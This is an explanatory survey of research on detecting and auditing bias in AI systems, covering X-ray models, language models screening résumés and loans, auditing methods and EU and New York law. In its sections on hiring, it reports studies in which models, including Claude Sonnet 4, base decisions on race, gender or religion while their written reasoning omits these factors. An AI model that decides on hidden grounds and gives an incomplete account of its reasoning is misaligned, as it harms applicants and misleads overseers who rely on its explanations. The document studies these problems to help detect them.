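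The two studies removed different attributes from different data and measured different gaps. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Suppose sick women score 0.6, healthy women 0.3, and the threshold for a diagnosis is 0.5. If a model lowers every woman's score by 0.2, the AUROC among women stays at 1 because all sick women still rank above all healthy ones, but the model now misses every sick woman. A small change in AUROC therefore doesn't show that sex or race has no effect on who gets a diagnosis.

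Linear removal also left information behind, as LEACE did on CelebA. A small neural network could still predict sex (AUROC 0.97) and race (AUROC 0.91) from the embeddings that Kim and colleagues had edited, so their results may not apply to a hospital that trains a more complex head.

### When shortcut detectors disagree

Running many checks might help if each has blind spots. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) present software that applies more than 20 shortcut detectors to a model's embeddings and counts how many flag a possible shortcut. They tested 13 detectors on seven backbones with CheXpert X-rays and four with MIMIC-CXR, looking for shortcuts related to sex, age and race. They also tested one backbone on CelebA, using three labels known to correlate with sex, such as blond hair.

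Three of the 13 detectors raised an alarm every time on simulated data that contained no shortcut, so an alarm from them is not evidence of a shortcut. The table shows how many alarms the other ten raised. Each X-ray column covers 11 combinations of backbone and dataset.

| Detector | Sex (of 11) | Age (of 11) | Race (of 11) | CelebA (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering of embeddings | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
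| Frequency analysis | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Fairness across combined groups | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Equalised odds | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Probe | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Statistical tests on each dimension | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Geometric comparison of groups | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Generalised cross-entropy (training losses) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Group DRO (training losses) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early-training clusters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

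Seven of the ten detectors agreed on every CelebA label, but no more than five agreed on any X-ray case. The clustering detector flagged every X-ray case and none of the CelebA ones, so a method that works in one domain may fail in another.

Even these counts may still be too high, because the frequency detector also always raised false alarms on simulated embeddings with 512 dimensions, and embeddings from RAD-DINO, one of the X-ray backbones, have 768. Without the frequency detector, clustering is the only detector that flagged race in three of the four MIMIC-CXR backbones. The geometric detector flagged all simulated data with 256 or more dimensions but none of the X-ray embeddings. Error rates on simulated data therefore seem to be a poor guide to how a detector behaves on real images.

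Cajas and colleagues argue that disagreement reveals how a model encodes an attribute. They suggest that the probe finds sex but misses race because models represent race in a more complex, nonlinear way. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' results, in which linear probes predicted race from all six foundation models, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.90. The software's probe learned from far fewer X-rays, about 1,300 to 2,000 per dataset, and its alarm threshold may be too high for a weaker signal. The results for age and race are also identical for every backbone, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to the detectors' yes-or-no thresholds.

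On X-rays with no abnormality, none of the ten usable detectors flagged sex in CheXpert, while three did in MIMIC-CXR. The result of such an audit therefore depends on the patients as well as the model. Cajas and colleagues recommend treating a flag as a reason for further tests, not as proof that the model uses the flagged attribute.

### Approved devices and local testing

These studies examined research models and public backbones, not commercial products. According to Trafton, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 882 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology. In 2024, Yang and colleagues pointed out that the FDA did not require tests on outside data and relied on the developer's own assessment.

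*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), a review, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) when researchers tested them at outside hospitals. Sensitivity (the share of sick patients they detect) stayed above 85% in most of those tests.

Fairness can deteriorate too, even if the developer's original claim was accurate. Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary model on CheXpert to recognise normal X-rays, and it misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, therefore advises hospitals to evaluate any outside model on their own patients and, if they have enough data, to train their own.

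## What have these checks found in language models that judge people?

Hospitals can find that a model that was fair elsewhere is not fair to their own patients. Employers who use language models to screen job applicants face a similar risk, because small changes to the prompt can alter which candidates a model selects.

### Anti-bias prompts in simple and realistic tests

In earlier hiring tests, telling a model not to discriminate almost eliminated racial and gender bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this instruction still works when the prompt is closer to real hiring.

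Karvonen and Marks gave models 111 résumés of IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They varied the names and pronouns on each résumé to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and kept the qualifications the same. They measured bias as the difference between two groups' interview rates. They tested four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement on equal opportunity, and averaged the results over all four.

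The realistic version added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the average advantage for Black candidates rose from 1.1 to 8.9 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4, from 0.5 to 8.4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 1.1 to 6.6 in GPT-4o. The largest average was 11.6 points, in Mistral Small 24B. Women also tended to do better than men, usually by a smaller margin.

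The bias also depended on the wording of the instruction. Mistral's bias was 4.1 points when the instruction explicitly ruled out favouring disadvantaged groups, but 14.9 points with an instruction to check for hidden assumptions. The statements about diversity on Meta's careers page don't seem to explain the preference, because the bias was about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted them.

Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering reduced the bias. Karvonen and Marks describe it as no longer measurable, although in their detailed results GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by 3.8 points on average. The bias grew again when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In Gemini, for example, it rose from 0.2 to 7.2 points.

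### Editing race and gender out of the activations

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias by editing the activations of four open models. They estimated the directions for race and gender from a separate set of artificial decision scenarios, so the edit had to work on résumés it was not fitted to. For race, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on scenarios about white and Black people and average its activations for each group, giving r₁ and r₂.
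2. Subtract r₂ from r₁, divide each component by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, b = (r₁ · u + r₂ · u)/2.
4. When the model reads a résumé, move its activations v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The edit applies at every layer and every position in the text, and a second correction does the same for gender.

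Suppose the group averages are (4, 3) and (2, 0), and the two activations have standard deviations of 1 and 2. The difference between the averages is (2, 3). Dividing by the standard deviations gives (2, 1.5), and rescaling to length 1 gives the race direction, (0.8, 0.6). The averages lie at 5.0 and 1.6 along this direction, so the midpoint is 3.3. The edit moves every candidate to that midpoint. For example, a candidate with activations of (5, 2) starts at 5.2, and the edit changes the activations to (3.48, 0.86).

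The midpoint matters in practice. Setting the component to zero instead left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The table shows the average advantage for Black candidates in percentage points, so a negative number means an advantage for white candidates. The last column gives the change in accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Simple test | With Meta's details | With details, after edit | MMLU |
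|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The edit worked much better than the instructions alone, with little loss of general ability except in Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was always below 2.5 points. This is true of the averages, in which opposite biases can cancel out, but with one of the four instructions the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

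The edit also raised Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate from 53.5% to 67.0%, which Karvonen and Marks attribute mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation seems incomplete. With the first instruction, the model originally accepted 43% of white candidates and 56% of Black candidates, and after the edit it accepted 72% and 73%. If the edit had removed only the influence of race, we would expect a rate somewhere between the original two. The direction probably overlaps with something else that affects the decision. A control with random directions, as in amnesic probing, would help rule out a general disturbance to the model.

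### Colleges in place of names

Employers often try to prevent discrimination by hiding names. To test whether this is enough, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added one line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either a historically Black one (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one in the same city (Georgetown or Emory).

When the prompt included Meta's details, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B both favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the edit, both models favoured candidates from the other colleges, Mistral by about 1 point and Gemma-3 12B by about 2.

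A college can signal prestige as well as race, so the preference alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race. The edit provides better evidence, because Karvonen and Marks had estimated its direction without using these colleges. The edit's success suggests that names and colleges affect the decision partly through a shared internal representation. If an employer hid only names, colleges could still affect the decision through that representation.

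### Is written reasoning evidence of fairness?

An employer could miss discrimination by relying on a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which might seem easier to check. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of biased models for references to race or gender, using keywords and GPT-4o, and found none. They looked most closely at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of the model's explanations mentioned either.

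In one case, the model accepted a candidate named Tamika Williams and rejected one named Todd Baker who had the same résumé. It described her government and military experience as transferable to the job but treated his as a weakness. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that affect decisions without appearing in the reasoning. Their method doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular factor in advance:

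1. Show a language model 30 example applications and ask it to suggest factors that might matter.
2. For each factor, have a language model write two versions of many applications, one that strengthens the factor and one that weakens or removes it. Discard factors whose versions also differ in other ways.
3. Ask the model under test for a decision and its reasoning on both versions.
4. Test whether the factor changes decisions more often in one direction than in the other.
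5. Look at the pairs with different decisions and check how often the model cites the factor as a reason. Discard the factor if this happens in more than 30% of them.

The fourth step uses McNemar's test, which ignores pairs where both versions get the same decision. If the model accepts only the first version in b pairs and only the second in c pairs, a common form of the statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

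Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs get different decisions. If they split 60 to 40, the statistic is 3.6, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If they split 70 to 30, the statistic is 15.2 and the probability is about 0.01%. The effect in that case is the difference between 70 and 30, which is 40 of 1,000 pairs, or 4 percentage points. Testing more factors makes a false positive more likely, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors. With 50 factors, a result needs a probability below 0.1%.

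The 30% threshold means that a factor the model rarely cites still counts as "unmentioned". Some tolerance is necessary because another language model checks the reasoning, and its judgements matched human ones on only 84% of a sample.

### Results for seven models and three tasks

Arcuschin and colleagues tested decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions. The hiring task reused the résumés from Karvonen and Marks. The table shows who benefited from each unmentioned factor and by how many percentage points. A range means that several versions of the same factor passed the test.

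| Model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Black 3.3 | Women 2.1, good English 3.5, formal tone 3.3 | Minorities 4.9–5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Women 5.0 | Good English 4.8, formal tone 4.4 | Minorities 4.7–5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Women 2.9 | Women 2.7–2.8, good English 2.1 | Women 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | Women 2.8–3.0, Black 2.8–3.4 | Women 1.5–1.7 | Women 2.6–2.7, minorities 2.6–2.9 |
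| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black 2.7–3.1 | Women 2.1 | None |
| QwQ-32B | Women 3.1–3.7, Black 3.5–5.1, Spanish speakers 4.0 | Women 2.2, minorities 2.0–2.2 | Women 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Women 2.8–5.1, Black 3.0–3.7 | Ethnic minorities 3.7–6.0, minority religions 3.7 | Minorities 4.6 |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial effect favoured minorities. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion, a net difference of about 92 approvals across 2,500 pairs. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decision differed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one version of the applicant and an acceptable risk for the other.

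The method identified religion and Spanish as factors without anyone having to suggest them, which is an advantage over testing only for race and gender. But it can find only factors that the first language model generates, and someone still has to decide whether each one is legitimate. Good English might matter for some jobs, for example, but it is hard to see why it should matter for a loan.

An empty cell is also weak evidence of fairness. Grok mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, so the 30% rule removed many factors from its results. It sometimes used these details as an argument and sometimes called them irrelevant. Whether a model mentions race therefore doesn't prove whether it used race.

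To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues used instructions to plant biases in Gemma 3 27B. The method found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and it correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated openly. Only 67% of the 52 effects in the main results have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, but the formula for these intervals treats the two versions of each application as independent samples. Ignoring the pairing usually makes the intervals too wide, so McNemar's test is more appropriate here.

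### A model that passes direct tests of stereotypes

After their initial training on text, most language models go through alignment training, which teaches them to follow instructions and social norms. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that this training can reduce one kind of bias while increasing another.

One study tested Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. The explicit test measured how far the model agreed with a stereotype, such as a link between "black" and "revolver". In the implicit test, the model had to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Random pairing would link "black" to the negative word 50% of the time.

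| Llama 3 70B | Biased answers, explicit test | "Black" paired with the negative word |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| After alignment | 8.1% | 91.4% |

One possible reason is that the aligned model represents "black" and "white" as colours, and so does not treat the task as sensitive. Sun and colleagues examined this in the smaller Llama 3 8B, using activation patching. They asked the model whether a blank word referred to race or colour, and replaced the activations for the blank with those for "black" or "white" from the pairing task. They then subtracted the resulting change in the probability of "race" from the change in the probability of "colour", so a positive result means a shift towards colour. The result was 0.188 for the aligned model and −0.022 for the original. With distinctively Black or white names, it was −0.345 for the aligned model, so it could still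 represent race when the context made it clear.

Replacing the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model on 431 ambiguous uses of the two words, each paired with a response that treated them as referring to race, reduced biased pairings to 42.4%. Both changes worked better in early layers than in late ones.

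This is good evidence that representing race affects the pairings, but the rest of the explanation is less certain. The 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit questions, so it did not show the contrast that Sun and colleagues wanted to explain. They also infer that recognising race triggers the model's safety training, but they did not observe this directly. In follow-up tests, some retrained versions failed to give a clear answer to about 17% of questions, which may account for part of their lower bias. Sun and colleagues also count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, even if the model is processing "black" as a colour.

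### Why do adding and removing race both reduce bias?

Sun and colleagues reduced bias by strengthening the representation of race, while Karvonen and Marks reduced it by removing the differences between racial groups. The two results are compatible because the tasks and the direction of the bias differed. Sun and colleagues used an ambiguous word-pairing task, where the bias was against Black people. Karvonen and Marks used a hiring task, where names made race fairly clear and the bias favoured Black candidates.

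Both cases could be explained if alignment makes a model answer more favourably about Black people when it detects that race is involved. Adding race to the pairing task would then offset a negative stereotype, and removing race from the hiring task would take away an unearned advantage. Sun and colleagues' results with names support this idea. When they used racially distinctive names instead of "black" and "white", the aligned 70B model linked the Black names to negative words only 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from random pairing.

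Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations, including ten pairs of models before and after alignment. Alignment made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large. Aligned models selected women 13% more often than equally qualified men, and Black candidates 8% more often than equally qualified white ones. In Olmo-3-32B, alignment also changed how the internal representations of gender and race contributed to the decision, in the same direction as the change in behaviour.

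The fivefold increase came as alignment made the models respond more strongly to nearly everything in the candidates' profiles. Before alignment, qualifications also had almost no effect on the models' decisions, so those decisions had little to do with the candidates.

It also increased a penalty for disabled candidates, whom aligned models selected 6% less often. An edit that removes only information about race and gender is not designed to correct that penalty. Whether to add or remove information about a group therefore depends on the task, and a developer has to measure the direction of the bias first. A stricter test of the shared explanation would apply both interventions to one model on both tasks.

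### Do newer models show the same bias?

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, each on 24,024 pairs of Black and white candidates. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white candidates by 2.1 points. The newer ones either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender.

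This suggests progress on simple tests, but it doesn't show that the newer models would pass the realistic test. Gao and colleagues gave each model a basic job posting and asked for a yes or no, without describing the company's culture or demanding that the model accept only the best candidates. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias under simple conditions, although, unlike Gao and colleagues, they used anti-bias instructions.

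The direction of the bias can also depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them older, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher average salaries, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of the gap arose because the male versions used terms like "technical" where the female ones used terms like "understanding". When the wording was identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. So an employer could find that a model favours women for interviews and men for pay.

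### Can internal checks give an early warning?

A model's internals might reveal a bias that simple tests miss. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such a bias in three small models. They estimated a direction for expertise by comparing the models' activations for statements by experts and beginners. They then measured where candidates fell along this direction in a version of Karvonen and Marks' hiring task.

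Racial and gender groups had different expertise scores, although the models hired them at similar rates. Moving the activations along the direction changed decisions. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, it could raise the hiring rate from 50% to 75% or lower it to 25%. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests can underestimate bias.

The results show that the models encode a difference between groups and that a large enough change along this direction affects hiring decisions. They don't show that the natural difference between groups affected any decisions, and the similar hiring rates suggest that its overall effect was small. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the score may not measure perceived competence in that model. The encoded group difference is a good reason to test the model under more realistic conditions, but it doesn't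 prove that the model discriminates.

Karvonen and Marks tried a similar idea with sparse autoencoders. Models seemed to become more biased in the realistic test when more features related to race or gender had influenced their decisions in the simple test. However, Karvonen and Marks had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they could not reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

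### What do developers report?

Developers report their own tests in the system cards they publish with new models. The bias sections of Anthropic's 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 have the same three headings: political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of questions about people from different social groups. None of these headings refers to hiring decisions or to a check of the model's internals, though Anthropic may have run such a check elsewhere. The company had the relevant expertise, since Marks was working there when he and Karvonen published their hiring study.

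Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the company as training and evaluating Claude for bias in terms of political even-handedness, which means treating opposing political views with equal care. A model could do this without treating job applicants equally, or the reverse.

A good BBQ score is more relevant to how a model treats people, but it supports a claim only about questions like those in the benchmark. Llama 3 70B rejected most stereotypes when Sun and colleagues asked about them directly, but still reproduced them in the pairing task. To support a claim about hiring, a developer would need to test the model on paired résumés under realistic prompts and report the interview rate for each group. An internal edit like Karvonen and Marks' could then help show whether any gap between the groups depends on the model's representation of race or gender.

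## What can an outside auditor verify?

Developers who test their own models choose the tests and decide which results to publish. An outside auditor can choose different tests, but how much the auditor can learn from them depends on how much access the developer gives.

### Three levels of access

An auditor with query access can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Some developers also supply explanations of those outputs, such as heatmaps or SHAP scores. An auditor with access to the internals can run the model independently, read its activations and change them.

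| Claim | Queries only | Developer's explanations | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model meets a fairness criterion | Yes, for the people sampled | No | Yes, for the people sampled |
| It holds up under a named shift | Yes, with labelled data from after the shift | No | Yes, with the same data |
| It uses an attribute | Yes, if the auditor can edit the attribute in the input | Only suggests what to test | Yes, if the auditor can isolate the attribute in the activations |
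| It does not encode an attribute | No | No | Only for the kinds of probe tried |
| Its backbone stays fair with a new head | No | No | Only for the heads and data tried |

An auditor can learn a lot from queries alone. Karvonen and Marks found racial bias in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 by changing the names on résumés and comparing the answers. But it takes many queries to estimate the gap between two groups' approval rates precisely. With 1,000 random applicants from each group and approval rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many queries.

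Some problems don't show up in a model's outputs. For example, Orgad and colleagues seemed to have removed bias from a language model, but most of it returned when they replaced the model's head. An auditor who could only query the model with its original head would have missed this.

An auditor who can query a model does not have to rely on the developer's SHAP explanations, because calculating SHAP requires only the model's outputs on altered inputs. Developers can also supply explanations and audit samples that make a model look fairer than it is. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that explanations calculated after the fact can never certify that a decision process is fair. In their view, a fair process would treat a person the same way if the person's protected attribute changed, and observed data cannot establish this without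 assumptions about cause and effect.

They illustrate the problem with two loan applicants who differ only in their group. The model approves both, but it penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. This pair's decisions therefore don't reveal the difference. But an auditor who can edit inputs could raise both applicants' debt step by step, and at some point the model should refuse one but not the other. An auditor can therefore test for this kind of unfairness without relying on an explanation.

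### Checking answers against private data

An auditor who has only the company's answers has to trust that they come from the model its customers use. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, reduce the need for trust by giving the auditor a set of labelled examples that the company has never seen. The auditor then checks two things:

1. Do the answers satisfy demographic parity?
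2. Is their error rate on the labelled examples below a chosen tolerance?

If the answers look fair but are wrong too often, the auditor has reason to suspect that they don't come from the real model.

The invented bank shows why the tolerance matters. Its two groups repay at different rates, so equal approval rates require at least 30 wrong decisions among the 200 applicants, or 15%. If the tolerance is just above 15%, answers with equal approval rates pass only if they contain almost no other mistakes, which is unlikely for a real model. A tolerance of 25% allows about 20 more wrong answers, so false answers could easily pass. If the tolerance is below 15%, the auditor would reject an honest bank that had given up some accuracy to equalise its approval rates.

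Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the chance of detecting false answers depends on the number of answers, the tolerance, and how far the true labels are from demographic parity. Detection is certain when that distance equals the tolerance. The chance is zero when the labels already satisfy demographic parity, because answers can then be both fair and accurate whether or not they are genuine.

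The guarantee requires the auditor's data to stay private, since a company that knew what the auditor considered plausible could always pass. It also requires an honest company's model to be accurate enough to fall within the tolerance. The calculation treats all models within the tolerance as equally likely, which simplifies the proof but is unlikely to be true of the models companies train.

In experiments on census records and CelebA portraits, gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points could go undetected without a strict tolerance. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then set the tolerance to the error rate of the best model they had trained for each task, and varied the audit size from 100 to 5,000 examples. For recognising smiles, the gap that could go undetected shrank to zero as the audit grew, but in the other three cases some of it remained. Smiles are easy to recognise, so competent models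 all have similar error rates and the auditor can set a strict tolerance. Predicting whether someone has a job is harder, so a high error rate on that task is weaker evidence of dishonesty.

### Scoring the explanations themselves

An auditor who receives several conflicting explanations needs a way to choose between them. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, propose a score called AXE, which measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output:

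1. Take the few features that the explanation ranks as most important for one person.
2. Find the people in a real dataset who are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the first person from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat for everyone in the dataset and report the share of correct predictions.

Suppose a lender approves every man and refuses every woman. If an explanation ranks sex as the most important feature, each person's neighbours all share that person's sex and received the same decision, so the prediction is always right. If it ranks income first, the neighbours include both men and women, and the prediction is often wrong.

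Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that based their decisions on sex or race alone, using data on credit, rearrest and crime rates. They compared a correct explanation, which named the protected attribute, with false ones that named an irrelevant feature. AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten set-ups, giving it 0.955 to 1.000 and the false ones 0.680 to 0.765. Of two older measures, which alter features and record how much the output changes, one scored the correct explanation higher in seven set-ups and the other in three.

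This was an easy test, because each model relied on a single feature of a table. The scores are better for comparing explanations than for judging one alone. On the crime data, for example, some features the model ignored scored 0.79.

AXE measures whether a feature predicts a model's output, which a feature can do even if the model never uses it. AXE therefore cannot determine on its own when a model uses a protected attribute, although Rawal and colleagues say it can. If a model decided only by postcode, and postcode matched protected group for 90% of people, an explanation that wrongly named group as the deciding feature would score about 0.9. An auditor who gets a high score for a protected attribute should change that attribute in the input and see whether the decision changes.

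### Querying for several groups at once

Audits become more expensive when there are many groups. Six groups form 15 pairs, and the auditor has to find the largest gap between any two. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, save queries by skipping those whose answers the auditor can already work out. Their "bias probes" compare decisions between groups and, unlike the probes in earlier sections, do not read activations. The procedure is:

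1. Start with a family of candidate models that the company might plausibly be using.
2. Pick one person from each group. If every remaining candidate gives the same comparison between their decisions, skip the query.
3. Otherwise, ask the company how the real model's decisions for these people compare.
4. Discard the candidates that disagree with the answer, and repeat.

The company reveals only comparisons. If two people receive the same decision, for example, the auditor does not learn whether the model approved or refused them. This makes the model harder to copy, which may make companies more willing to cooperate.

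Ajarra and Basu tested the method on data about loans, rearrest and students' grades. After 1,000 queries, it generally estimated the largest gap more accurately than sampling each group separately or trying to reconstruct the whole model, but reconstruction was almost exact when it identified the right candidate. The new method also shows where gaps are largest. In the COMPAS data on rearrest, the racial gap was larger among people with several earlier arrests, although Ajarra and Basu warn that such patterns do not show what caused the gap.

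A more cautious version allows for false answers by asking about several similar sets of people and taking the most common answer. In a test on COMPAS where each answer had up to a 40% chance of being false, the error in the estimated gap rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The guarantee holds only if each answer has less than a 50% chance of being false and similar people receive similar decisions.

The auditor also has to know enough about the real model to include it among the candidates. This is realistic for the linear models, random forests and small neural networks in these experiments, but would be much harder for a large language model.

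### How much can a limited audit guarantee?

Even if every answer is genuine, an audit covers only some of a model's decisions. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how unfair a deployed model could be if the auditor knows only that it agrees with the recorded answers. Suppose the audited model approves half of each of two groups of 1,000 people, and the auditor checks 200 decisions. Their theorem implies that a model consistent with all 200 could still have a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups' approval rates, however carefully the auditor chose whom to check.

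This is a worst case, which assumes a model flexible enough to give any answer for any person. When Verma and colleagues used logistic regression and small neural networks, the possible gaps were much smaller. Larger audits reduced them further but did not eliminate them.

The same 200 answers are much more informative if the model is certain not to change. A random sample of 100 people from each group would then estimate the gap to within about 14 percentage points. Auditors therefore need either a way to hold the company to one model or permission to keep checking after deployment. Verma and colleagues suggest studying repeated audits and continuous monitoring, since their theorem covers only a single audit.

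### Cryptographic proofs of fairness

A company can use cryptography to commit to one model without making the model public. It first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's parameters. The code does not reveal the parameters, but the company cannot feasibly find different parameters that match it. The company then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model satisfies a stated criterion. Anyone who checks the proof can confirm this but learns nothing else about the model.

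The obvious way to verify a model's fairness is to have the company prove that it ran the model correctly on every record in a test set, but this takes a lot of computation. *FairZK* (2025) instead measures fairness from the model's parameters and some summary information about the inputs, without using any particular dataset. Among other things, it calculates the spectral norm of a weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply the distance between two inputs. If two groups' average inputs differ by 0.1 and a linear layer has a spectral norm of 3, its average outputs for the two groups can differ by at most 0.3.

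FairZK produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. That model is large compared with most models for tabular data, but Mistral Small 24B, one of the language models in Karvonen and Marks' hiring tests, is about 500 times larger. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues wrote in 2025 that cryptographic audits were more intrusive and technically restrictive than ordinary ones, and that companies had not yet adopted them.

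A valid proof covers only the stated criterion, so a proof that the bank's model satisfies demographic parity would not show that the model satisfies equalised odds or ignores the applicant's group. With a method like FairZK, the result also depends on the summary information about the inputs. If that information describes last year's applicants and this year's are different, the model can treat current applicants unfairly even though the proof is valid.

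Applicants also need to know that the decisions about them came from the committed model. A single proof about the model cannot show this, so the company would have to supply a further proof with each decision.

### What does the law ask for?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated tools used in employment decisions. These audits report impact ratios, which are each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. An auditor can calculate this from a record of decisions without seeing the model.

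An impact ratio of 1 for every group means demographic parity, so impact ratios share that criterion's weaknesses, such as ignoring who was qualified. They also describe only the applicants in the record and could change if an employer used a different prompt.

The European Union's AI Act covers more uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software and credit scoring systems among the high-risk ones. Developers of high-risk systems must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 15 also requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

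Comparing how a system treats different groups requires knowing, or at least estimating, who belongs to which group. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the original Act to make it easier to look for bias. The Act let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data for this purpose in exceptional cases. The amendment extends that permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the developers and users of other AI systems, but only where the processing is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards.

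The amendment also postponed the duties on high-risk systems, so they do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline gives the present dates:

| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Neither New York's impact ratios nor these European duties on bias and robustness specifically require evidence about a model's internals, so a developer could try to meet them by testing only the model's outputs. Ajarra and Basu point out that Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, such as the refusal of a loan. But that right is for the person affected, and an explanation of one decision does not establish that the model treats groups fairly.

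Regulators may still be able to get more access than a private auditor. The amendment gives the EU's AI Office powers to request information and carry out inspections for the systems it supervises. These include many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, so a hiring tool could be covered if its developer also made the language model behind it.

Technical standards could also make the European duties more specific. Under the Act, a system that conforms to the official standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, so the standards will strongly influence what evidence developers produce. According to the European Parliament, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.
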